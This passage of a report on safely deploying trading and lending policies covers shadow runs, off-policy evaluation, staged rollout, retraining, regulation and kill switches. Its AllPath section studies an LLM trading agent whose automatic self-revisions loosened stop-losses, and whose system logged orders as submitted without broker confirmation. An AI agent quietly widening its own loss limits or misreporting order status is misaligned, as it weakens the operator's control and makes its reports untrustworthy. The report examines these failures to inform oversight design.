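The shadow record is least reliable for the fills that look best. Suppose the policy places a shadow bid for 100 shares at 49.99, behind existing bids for 5,000 shares. Sellers then sell 2,000 shares at that price, and the price rises. A program that counts any trade at 49.99 as a fill will record a cheap purchase, but a real order would probably not have filled. If the price had instead fallen to 49.98, the real order would have filled, but the shares would already have been worth less.

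Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) measured this with real orders in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*. Over one week in 2024, they placed 232,897 orders of the smallest permitted size in a Bitcoin futures market, always at the best bid or offer, and cancelled any order if the price moved away from it. About 55% filled. The chance of a fill ranged from about 30%, when the queue was long on the order's own side and short on the opposite side, to over 90% when the queues were reversed. The orders most likely to fill also tended to have the worst returns afterwards.

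Other traders' past orders are a poor substitute for such an experiment. With queues of equal length, Albers and colleagues found a fill rate of about 50%, but a study they cite, which used other traders' orders, found less than 2%. Traders place and cancel orders for reasons an outsider cannot see, and this changes the fill rate.

Even an order to buy immediately at the offer may fail if many traders are racing to react to the same signal. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) suggests treating the fill as certain only if the next market event comes too late to be part of the same race. Otherwise, the simulator should fill the order with some probability, which the firm can estimate from its own missed orders. A new policy in shadow has no missed orders of its own, so the firm would have to use the baseline's.

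### How the market would have reacted

A shadow order also leaves the price unchanged, so the firm needs a model to estimate its effect. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* used one in which the immediate effect of a trade is proportional to

√(q / V),

where q is the number of shares traded and V is the market's volume in that minute. Trading 4% of the volume therefore moves the price twice as much as trading 1%. The effect then fades exponentially.

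The researchers fitted this model to minute-by-minute data on more than 400 American shares, then tested it on data they had not used for fitting. They dropped the roughly one-third of shares for which it explained less than 2% of the variation in returns. For the rest, it explained only about 2% to 10%.

A low figure is not surprising, because news and other traders cause most price changes from one minute to the next. The model could still be about right on average. However, the researchers fitted it to the whole market's buying and selling, so it does not directly measure how prices respond to one broker's orders. The results also do not cover the shares that the researchers dropped.

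In the simulator, the best learned policy traded at an average of 2.13 basis points worse than the starting price, compared with 5.23 for a schedule that follows expected volume. But a strategy that chose its pace at random averaged 3.77 basis points worse, so almost half of the learned policy's advantage over the schedule required no learning. Each figure had a standard error of about 1 basis point.

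The learned policy's advantage over the schedule is about 3 basis points, or 1.5 cents on a $50 share. The impact model's error could plausibly be that large. The learned policies also traded more heavily at the start of an order, so their results would probably worsen more than the schedule's if the model underestimated impact. The researchers describe their results as "not predictions of live execution". A firm can check how much the results depend on the impact model by rerunning the simulation with the impact halved and doubled. If the ranking of the policies changes, the simulation is not a good basis for choosing between them.

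### Estimating results from the baseline's records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have performed, using real outcomes recorded under another policy instead of imaginary fills. The baseline's trades or loans provide the outcomes, and the shadow run provides the new policy's choice in each case.

The inverse-propensity estimator is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

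Here n is the number of records, xᵢ contains the inputs, aᵢ is the action the baseline took, and rᵢ is the result. The baseline took that action with probability μ, called its propensity, and the new policy would take it with probability π. The weight wᵢ corrects for the baseline taking some actions less often than the new policy would.

Suppose the baseline usually waits at the bid but buys at the offer a random 10% of the time, while the new policy would always buy at the offer. Out of 1,000 records, about 100 show a purchase at the offer, and each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The other 900 get a weight of zero. If those 100 purchases saved an average of 3 cents a share against some benchmark, the new policy's estimated average saving is (100 × 10 × 3)/1,000 = 3 cents a share.

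The 1,000 records therefore give an estimate only about as precise as 100 useful records would. If the saving per purchase has a standard deviation of 20 cents, the standard error is about 2 cents, and the 3-cent saving could easily be luck. With 1,000 useful records, the standard error would be about 0.6 cents. The usual summary is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which here is 1,000²/10,000 = 100. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses it to judge in advance which estimates are the riskiest.

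Chance also affects how many useful records there are. If the baseline happened to buy aggressively 110 times, with the same average saving, the estimate would rise to 3.3 cents for no good reason. The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by starting from a prediction:

V = (1/n) Σ [q̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

Here q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is a model's prediction for the action the baseline took, and q̂(xᵢ, π) is the model's average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. Suppose the model always predicts a saving of 2.5 cents for buying at the offer, and the 110 real results are on average 0.5 cents better than predicted. The estimate is then 2.5 + (110 × 10 × 0.5)/1,000 = 3.05 cents. The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. A firm that logs its baseline's probabilities already has the propensities.

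Both formulas treat each decision separately. To evaluate a whole sequence, the firm has to multiply the probabilities. Only about one record in 1,000 would show the baseline buying aggressively three minutes in a row, so 1,000 records provide almost no evidence about a policy that buys aggressively all day.

### When the baseline never took the action

If the baseline never bought at the offer, μ is zero and there are no such purchases to weight. Even a large number of records then cannot support an estimate without further assumptions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a baseline that never varies its choice as the extreme case of this problem. Many hand-written policies work this way, including a lender's fixed cut-off.

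If the baseline has never tried some of the new policy's choices, the inverse-propensity formula counts their savings as zero, without warning. Suppose the baseline has tried the new policy's choice in 80% of situations, with an average saving of 1 cent, but never in the other 20%. The formula gives 0.8 cents. If savings can range from −10 to +10 cents, the true average could be anywhere from −1.2 to +2.8 cents. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods for calculating such bounds, and for narrowing them by assuming, for example, that similar cases have similar results.

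The difference between two policies is sometimes easier to estimate than the value of either one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) develops this idea for AI agents choosing software tools. Where both policies make the same choice, the difference is zero, even if the outcome of that choice is unknown.

Suppose a lender's new policy agrees with the baseline on 9,600 of 10,000 applicants. It would refuse 100 people whom the baseline approved and approve 300 whom the baseline refused. Each loan is for $1,000 and, as in the first lending example, earns $80 if the borrower repays and loses $640 after a default. If 20 of the 100 defaulted, the 100 loans lost $6,400 in total, which the new policy would have saved. Lending to the other 300 could have produced anything from a profit of $24,000 to a loss of $192,000.

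The lender can still calculate that the new policy is better if no more than 42 of the 300 applicants (14%) would default. If the baseline refused them because it estimated their default risk at 25%, the lender needs a good reason to trust the new estimate.

*Counterfactual Tool Ranking* also proposes keeping the baseline's action when the records cannot support a comparison. Here the lender would refuse the 100 and continue to refuse the 300, for a measured gain of $6,400. This rule is safe for one change of policy, but if a lender with a fixed cut-off always followed it, each new policy could only refuse more people than the last.

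### A test on randomly approved loans

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) includes loan outcomes for some real applicants whom the lender would normally have rejected. The data came from Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, and covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. Of the normally accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random sample.

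The researchers trained a model on accepted applicants, predicted its performance in several ways, and checked the predictions against the random sample. One measure was the proportion of loans that would go bad if the lender approved only the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

| Evaluation method | Typical error in the bad-loan rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 3.6 |
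| Reweighted accepted applicants | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | 11.7 |
| Bayesian method | 1.3 |

Evaluating the model on accepted applicants also gave a poor estimate of how well it would rank people by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the estimate was typically off by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the Bayesian method.

The doubly robust estimator did worst because it needs predictions for applicants the lender refused, and the lender had no repayment data for them. Kozodoi and colleagues also had to adapt the method to lending. This result is not evidence against using the estimator where the baseline chose at random, as in the trading example.

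Their Bayesian method includes the rejected applicants in the evaluation by randomly assigning them outcomes. If the lender's earlier score gives an applicant a 70% chance of a bad loan, the program marks the loan as bad with 70% probability. It does this for every rejected applicant, calculates the model's performance, and repeats until the average performance stabilizes. The result depends on the earlier score, which may be wrong about people the lender has always refused. In simulations, however, even a poor score gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants.

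The researchers estimate that a lender using this method to choose its approval rate would increase its profit by about 8%, or $29.27 on an average loan of $375. They calculated this gain from assumed loan terms, with an average interest rate of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed after a default. The 8% is evidently a share of the $375 loan, not of the profit. Under the same assumptions, a loan with a 22% chance of going bad earns only about $17 on average. The paper also reports a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, which is inconsistent with the $29.27 estimate.

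The researchers tested accuracy on real outcomes, so the evidence for more accurate evaluation is much stronger than the evidence for any particular profit. The sample came from one lender with unusually risky applicants, and the errors might be smaller at a bank that approves most applicants. A lender without randomly approved loans, which cost money to obtain, cannot run the same check.

### How long a shadow run should last

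For operational faults, the number of decisions matters more than the number of days. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) suggests at least 100 trials for each step of an AI agent's work, with a stable average over the last 50. A trading firm should want far more. If a policy makes n independent decisions without a fault, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 faultless decisions, that limit is one in 1,000, so a policy that makes thousands of decisions a day could still have several faults a day.

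An execution policy can make 3,000 decisions in a morning, but all of them will be made under the same market conditions. Its shadow run should therefore include month-ends, days when options expire, and some volatile trading. A month or two seems reasonable. If the market stays calm, the firm can replay a past crisis through the same system.

Extending the shadow run to prove that the policy saves money makes little sense. In the January 2026 study, 4,900 orders still left a standard error of about 1 basis point, and a broker with 50 such orders a day would need almost five months to collect that many. Comparing both policies on the same orders would remove some noise, but the shadow policy's fills would still be hypothetical.

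A lender can find most data faults within a few weeks, but even the first defaults take about four months to appear. Insurers face a similar delay. Burning Cost's *Your champion challenger test has no audit trail* (2026), a blog post about software for pricing insurance, estimates that comparing how many customers accept two sets of prices would take 5 months, but comparing claims would take 29 months.

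The lender can avoid most of this wait by running the new policy on applications from 15 months ago, using only the information it had at the time. If the lender approved 3,000 of those applications for one-year loans and 10% defaulted, the standard error of that rate is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to check the new model's predictions for approved applicants. A longer shadow run would add more recent loans but would never show whether applicants the baseline refused would have repaid.

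A firm might set criteria like these for leaving shadow:

| Check | Execution policy | Lending policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 trading days and 100,000 decisions | 6 weeks and 5,000 applications |
| Data faults | None unexplained in the last 10 days | None unexplained in the last 2,000 applications |
| Delay | 99.9% of decisions within 100 milliseconds | 99% of decisions within 30 seconds |
| Hard limits | Overrides on fewer than 1% of proposals | No proposals above the legal rate cap |
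| Stability | Same proposal when given the same inputs | Same decision when given the same inputs |
| Outcomes | Still ahead of the baseline with impact doubled | Default predictions within 1 percentage point on old loans |

These numbers are illustrative, and each firm should choose its own based on what a mistake would cost. A policy that chooses at random will need a different stability check, such as whether its probabilities stay the same. If the firm changes the policy during the run, it should restart the count, because the earlier decisions came from a policy it no longer plans to use.

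## First live use and later changes

A policy makes no real trades or loans during its shadow run. Only live use can show how prices react to its orders, or whether applicants it accepts but the baseline would reject repay their loans. Firms therefore start a new policy on a small amount of real business, keep the baseline ready to take over, and raise the limits in steps.

### Before the first live order

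The European rules for this stage are in Articles 5 to 8 of RTS 6, and the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems* has the British version. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise any algorithm that executes orders and any substantial update to it. The firm must record the date and nature of each material software change, who made it and who approved it.

Article 6 requires a *conformance test*, which checks that the algorithm processes the exchange's data adequately and interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic, the rules for pairing buyers with sellers. For example, a firm might send an order to the exchange's test system, have half of it filled, and check that the policy still counts the other half as waiting. The test does not assess whether the policy's orders are good ones. The firm must repeat it before each material update and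 whenever the exchange materially changes its own systems.

Under Article 7, firms must test for unintended behavior and disorderly trading in an environment separate from their live systems. A shadow run that shares those systems would probably not meet this requirement by itself.

Article 8 requires a firm to set limits on four things before deploying an algorithm. The article gives no values, so the ones in this table are illustrative.

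| What the firm must limit | Example for a pilot |
|---|---|
| Number of financial instruments | 5 shares |
| Price, value and number of orders | Within 0.5% of the mid price, up to $10,000 each, 200 a day |
| The strategy's positions | $50,000 in total |
| Number of trading venues | 1 exchange |

In the worst case under these limits, the policy would always buy at the top of its price range and sell at the bottom. It could make 100 round trips a day and lose about $100 on each, or roughly $10,000 in total. A 10% fall in prices would cost another $5,000 on a full position. If the gateway worked, a faulty release like Knight Capital's would cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of millions.

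Article 8 doesn't mention raising the limits in stages, but ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including new instruments, new exchanges and changed risk thresholds. Nearly every step up from a pilot involves at least one of these changes.

### Raising the limits in stages

A firm might use stages like these, again with illustrative numbers:

| Stage | Execution policy | Lending policy |
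|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The limits above, for 5 days | 1% of applicants, up to $2,000 each, for 1 month |
| Small share | 5% of parent orders, up to $500,000 each, for 20 days | 5% of applicants, up to $5,000 each, for 9 months |
| Large share | Half of parent orders, up to $3 million each, for 3 months | Half of applicants, up to $10,000 each, for 12 months |
| Full use | All orders, under the firm's ordinary limits | All applicants, under the lender's ordinary limits |

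The trading pilot tests confirmations, partial fills and cancellations, which a shadow run cannot test. The pilot shows little about the cost of large orders. Under the square-root model of price impact described earlier, an order 100 times as large moves the price 10 times as far, so the firm needs to watch costs again at each new size.

A lender has to wait much longer at each stage because defaults are slow to appear. If it started the new policy at 5% of applicants and doubled the share every month, it would be using the policy for 80% of them by the fifth month, when the first defaults appeared. If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and stays at 5% for nine months, it makes only 450 loans under the new policy. If these average $4,000 and 30% of them default instead of the usual 10%, there are 90 extra defaults. At a loss of 60% of the principal, they cost $216,000, which a lender of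 that size can afford.

The firm should decide in advance which results will send business back to the baseline, such as an unexplained data fault or a loss above a set amount. A trading firm also has to handle unfinished orders when it switches back. Suppose the new policy has bought 20,000 of the pension fund's 48,000 shares and has an order for 500 waiting when it fails a test. The firm should cancel that order and wait for the exchange to confirm before using the baseline to buy the remaining 28,000. Otherwise, the order could still fill, leaving the fund with 48,500 shares. A lender can send new applicants to the baseline at once, but it still owns the loans the new policy approved.

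The FCA's August 2025 review of ten trading firms found that they deployed algorithms slowly and in phases, sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining them closely. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents, then requested more data and held meetings. Before an existing algorithm entered a new market, many firms reviewed it as they would a new algorithm, even if it had run elsewhere for years. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor, and some firms checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

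The main gaps were in documentation and responsibility. Some firms had no formal written procedure for deployment, and it was often unclear who was responsible for key parts of the process. Some had not defined what counted as a material change, or did not report deployments to the board. Some users of outside algorithms had a limited understanding of how the supplier had developed them.

The review created no new requirements. It is evidence of what careful firms do, but not of how well their practices work, because the FCA published no figures on how many pilots found a fault or how much money the pilots saved.

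### The champion and the challenger

Lenders often call the policy in use the *champion* and its possible replacement the *challenger*. FinRegLab instead uses "champion" for the new model that developers choose to submit for validation. During validation, staff independent of the developers recreate the model from its data and test it on data from a later period. Some lenders study the *swap set*, the applicants whom one model would approve and the other would refuse.

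In a live comparison, the lender assigns applicants at random to the champion or the challenger policy. If staff chose who went to the challenger, they might pick the easier cases. Applicants who reapply should stay with the same policy, or they could keep reapplying until they reached the more generous one.

The lender should compare profit per applicant, because a default rate covers only the people each policy approved. Suppose each loan earns $80 if the borrower repays and loses $640 after a default, and each policy receives 10,000 applicants:

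| | Champion | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Default rate | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Profit per applicant | $13.44 | $14.17 |

About 10% of the challenger's extra 1,000 loans default, which is below the lender's break-even rate of 11%, so the challenger earns more despite having more defaults. Affordability rules must apply equally to both groups.

In a more efficient test, both policies score every applicant. In the earlier example, the policies agreed on 9,600 of 10,000 applicants. If the loan terms are also the same, those applicants add only noise to the comparison. The lender can give them the agreed decision and randomise only the other 400.

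FinRegLab describes a more cautious pilot called a *second-look model*, which assesses only applicants the main model has refused and can approve some of them. Because it cannot refuse anyone the main model would accept, it reduces the risk of complaints. However, the lender cannot use it to screen out bad loans that the main model approves, and generally doesn't use it to improve prices.

Second-look models also complicate refusal notices. Many lenders take the reasons from the main model, since it produced the refusal. Others think the reasons should also explain why the second model did not approve the applicant.

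### How many orders or loans a comparison needs

A firm can estimate the necessary number with

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of orders or loans for each policy, σ is the standard deviation of the individual results, and δ is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

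The simulated orders in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* suggest a σ of about 70 basis points, and the best learned policy beat the volume schedule by about 3 basis points. With these values, the formula gives about 8,500 orders for each policy, or 17,000 in total. A broker with 50 such orders a day would need about 16 months. If the new policy received only 10% of the orders, the test would take almost four years.

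Removing noise shortens the test. If the broker can halve σ by subtracting the general movement of the market from each result, the evenly split test takes about four months.

For defaults, σ² is approximately p(1 − p), where p is the default rate. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 loans under each policy. At 1,000 loans a month, the lender would need 27 months to make these loans and then up to another year to see the results. But a rise from 10% to 30% would normally show up with about 60 loans under each policy. Small early stages are therefore useful for catching serious harm, but a modest improvement can be proven only in later stages, if at all.

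Staff will look at the results before 16 months have passed, and repeated checks make false findings more likely. Suppose two policies are equally good and staff compare them at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each check has a 5% chance of a false finding, but the chance of at least one false finding across the ten checks is about 19%.

A *sequential test* corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold. With ten checks, a threshold of about 2.56 standard errors at each check brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. The firm may need up to 30% more orders to keep its 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but it can stop early if the difference is large.

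It makes sense for the firm to return to the baseline on fairly weak evidence of harm, but to require the stricter threshold before claiming an improvement and expanding the new policy. If the firm wrongly concludes that the new policy is better, every customer gets a worse one, whereas a false alarm only returns business to a baseline that was already working. The firm can stop for a clear fault, such as an order based on yesterday's prices, without a statistical test.

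### Retraining makes a new policy

All this testing applies to one version of the policy. Retraining can change any of the policy's decisions, even if the code, inputs and name stay the same. A firm that retrains every week but needs four months to test a version will never finish testing the version it is using.

In a non-binding briefing, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance, and says firms must test after each one. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every retraining. But for retraining specifically, ESMA says only that it would be good practice to consider retesting. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change in a model's output.

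According to FinRegLab, many lenders set conditions under which they can refit a model to new data without repeating the full validation. They typically define in advance which changes are significant enough to require more validation, such as a new use or meaningfully different inputs.

Neither source gives a number, but a firm can turn the principle into a rule by measuring how many decisions have changed since the last approval. It keeps a fixed set of past cases, runs both the approved version and the retrained one on them, and calculates

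D = number of cases with a different decision / total number of cases.

For an execution policy, D could instead be the average change in order size, as a percentage of the approved version's average order.

D must be measured against the last approved version, not the previous month's. Suppose a lender requires a new approval when D exceeds 5%, and each monthly refit changes 2% of decisions. If D is measured against the previous month's version, it stays at 2% and never triggers a review, even though up to 24% of decisions could have changed after a year. If the lender uses the approved version instead, D could reach 6% and trigger a review in the third month. The review should come later if some changes reverse earlier ones, because the policy has then moved less from the approved version.

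A workable set of thresholds might be:

| Change since the last approval | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% of decisions | Runs automated tests, then deploys the new version |
| 1% to 5% | Has a designated person review the changed decisions, then restarts with a small share of business |
| Over 5%, or any new input, market or type of action | Repeats the full process, including the shadow run |

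The firm should calculate D separately for important groups of cases. If 5% of cases come from market crises and the new version decides 40% of those differently, they add only 2 percentage points to the overall D. The firm should also check how large the biggest changes are, because an order that grows from 100 shares to 100,000 counts as only one changed decision.

A low D does not show that the policy is still good, because the market may have changed while the policy stayed the same. The firm must therefore monitor results as well. It must also keep the approved version, and the software it runs on, in working order so that it can use that version for comparison and go back to it if necessary.

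A policy that learns continuously has no separate versions to compare. The firm can instead let a copy learn while a frozen version trades, and replace the frozen version only after these checks. The live policy then adapts more slowly, but without a frozen version the person who authorised the policy under Article 5 cannot know what they authorised.

### AllPath, an agent that revises its own strategies

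*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports on a trading agent, built on language models, that proposed changes to its own rules. The agent traded American shares and options in a paper-trading account. A second account recorded the operator's real holdings but never sent orders. Each strategy was a file containing an investment thesis and rules for buying and selling. Ordinary code applied the rules during the day, and each night the agent reviewed the results and could propose a revision.

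From 11 to 27 August 2026, the operator had to approve every revision. For the next five weeks, revisions from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed three checks in code:

- The strategy file had not changed since the agent wrote the proposal.
- The version number had increased.
- The proposal changed only the thesis and the rules, not the agent's level of authority or whether the strategy was active.

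The agent could therefore loosen a stop-loss but could not give itself permission to trade without approval. A large enough fall in the account's value would have restored the requirement for human approval, but this never happened. Revisions the agent proposed in conversation with the operator always needed approval.

| Revisions | Proposed | Took effect | Rejected | Replaced by a newer proposal |
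|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly, with human approval | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly, automatic | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| From conversations, with human approval | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

In the first period, the operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide. One approved revision fixed a serious mistake. A strategy for Nvidia shares was meant to stop buying once the holding reached 12% of the portfolio, and its file gave the cap as 12. The system measured holdings as decimals, with 12% as 0.12, so the holding was always below 12 and the cap had never worked.

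The operator expected semiconductor prices to fall back, so rejected two proposals to buy more shares after prices had risen. Both proposals had passed the checks in code, which could not evaluate a forecast.

The automatic revisions added 19 trading rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Zhang and Li point out that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. Still, the removals suggest that the operator was doing much of the same review about a week after the rules took effect instead of beforehand.

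These figures suggest a compromise in which the operator approves only the revisions that add rules. Only 16 of the 56 automatic revisions did so, or about three a week, and the operator would have seen all 11 of the removed rules before they took effect. A firm might also require approval for looser stop-losses. Five of the nine revised price thresholds for selling moved further from the market price, which allows larger losses, and the code treated them the same as the four that moved closer.

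Some of the worst failures were unrelated to the revisions. All four live strategies were marked as drafts for days, so nothing was monitoring their stop-losses, although every screen displayed them normally. Later, the system recorded orders as submitted even though the broker's replies contained no order number, and it used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. The operator found both problems by hand.

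The study covers one system and one operator, Zhang. Market conditions also differed between the two periods, so comparing them does not show which way of approving revisions is safer. Zhang and Li did not report the account's return because seven and a half weeks is too short to judge performance. The study is most useful as a record of what simple checks in code let through.

### American guidance on model risk

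On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the model guidance that American banks had used since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from suppliers.

The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A machine-learned credit score clearly qualifies. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

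The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so an agent like AllPath would fall outside it even at a large bank. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so many of a gateway's hard limits would not count as models. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could test its credit score thoroughly without ever testing the cap meant to contain it.

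The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Banks still have to follow the law, including the rules on refusal notices.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to models that are. The agency suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure instead of how technically sophisticated the system is. By that standard, a simple agent that can start transactions may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

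The OCC framework's position on later changes is close to ESMA's. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that banks may reassess a use after a material change and adapt validation to how fast the system changes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that one-time validation may be insufficient when updates alter a system's behavior. The framework is not enforceable either.

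In April, the agencies also promised to publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", to collect views before any decision on new rules. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and searches up to early December 2026 found no sign of it. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. In it, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experimentation.

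## Kill switches

A policy that passes a shadow run and a pilot can still go wrong months later because of a frozen price feed, a faulty update or a market unlike any it has traded in. A kill switch stops the policy from trading until someone restarts it, whereas a hard limit only rejects individual orders and the policy can keep sending others.

### The five parts of a stop

Suppose a policy quotes prices in 20 shares, and the firm will accept a loss of up to $300,000 a day. At 10:42, a monitoring program calculates that the policy has lost $304,000. A complete stop has five parts:

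- The *trigger* is the condition that starts the stop, here a loss above $300,000.
- The *authority* is the program or person entitled to act on the trigger. A program can act alone on a clear number, but a risk manager may have to judge a vaguer sign, such as a run of odd orders.
- The *action* is what the switch does. Here the gateway rejects the policy's new orders, and the firm asks the exchange to cancel the 40 that are waiting.
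- The *confirmation* is the check that the action worked. The exchange confirms 37 cancellations and reports that two orders filled first. It doesn't answer about the last one, so the firm must treat that order as live and telephone the exchange.
- The *restart* is the procedure for letting the policy trade again.

One person should be able to stop a policy, but restarting it should take at least two, because a needless stop usually costs much less than a late one. Xia and colleagues found that research on trading agents often mentions kill switches but rarely describes them fully enough to reproduce, so published designs give little help with the details.

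### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When Knight Capital's order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, the firm had no procedure for halting it, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

To prepare the router for a new retail order programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop when a parent order was filled, without retesting the function. On the missed server, the flag therefore switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped buying or selling when the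 parent order was filled.

Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, and lost more than $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

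Senior staff saw the position growing at the open. It was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's price collar did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, including these 212.

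Staff looked for the fault without first stopping the router, so it kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This restored the earlier version, which was the faulty one, and switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

A working switch would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The two positions together reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Even if the switch had taken a minute to work, the position would have been only about $150 million. If losses had grown in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $10 million, and probably less, because a smaller position is cheaper to unwind.

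Knight had the technology for a kill switch, and by the time of the SEC's order, certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit. According to Markets Media, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago listed a kill switch among the controls that could have reduced the damage, along with limits on order rates, positions and losses.

### A wrong price at Moonwell

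In a smaller case in 2026, staff found the fault but could not act on it. On 15 February, an update caused Moonwell, a crypto platform where users borrow against deposits, to value a token called cbETH at about $1 instead of more than $2,000. At that price, the deposits no longer appeared to cover the loans, and trading bots seized more than 1,000 units of cbETH within minutes. Azernews' *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) puts the loss at about $1.8 million.

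Moonwell's team noticed the problem soon after it began, but internal rules required special approval for urgent changes, which delayed the stop. Such rules make sense for a change that moves customers' money, but a temporary pause should not need the same approval. An automatic trigger would have been faster still. The price fell by 99.95% in one update, which would have set off a rule that paused seizures after any sudden fall of more than half until a second source confirmed the price.

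Azernews describes the system as using AI, but the fault it reports was a misconfigured price component. A learned policy given the same price could have made the same mistake.

### Choosing the triggers

Each trigger suits a different fault. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $300,000 since the open | Persistently bad trades |
| Drawdown | $300,000 below the day's highest profit | A good morning followed by a bad afternoon |
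| Message rate | 500 messages in one second | A loop |
| Stale data | No new price for 2 seconds in a busy share | A frozen feed |
| Mismatch | 60,000 shares in the firm's records, 75,000 in the broker's | Missing or double-counted trades |
| Lost heartbeat | No signal for 3 seconds | A crash or a broken connection |

Unlike a loss trigger, which acts only after the firm has lost money, a drawdown trigger can act while the policy is still in profit. If the policy is $400,000 ahead at noon and $50,000 ahead at three o'clock, it has given up $350,000, which would trip a $300,000 drawdown limit but not a loss limit.

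The other triggers can fire before any loss occurs. Message limits also protect the exchange. In February 2026, the Chicago Board of Trade fined a trading firm $95,000 for disruptive activity before the open (Sikder, 2026, *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group*). The firm settled without admitting or denying the violations.

Stale data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, less than a year before its larger loss. After a weekend test of its backup systems, one desk kept using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning. A check for prices that have stopped moving might miss this fault because recorded prices can keep changing, so a firm should also check the timestamp on each price.

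Article 17 of RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if those records arrive in real time. Brief differences are normal because a trade can reach one system before another, so a kill switch triggered by mismatches could wait until a difference has lasted ten seconds.

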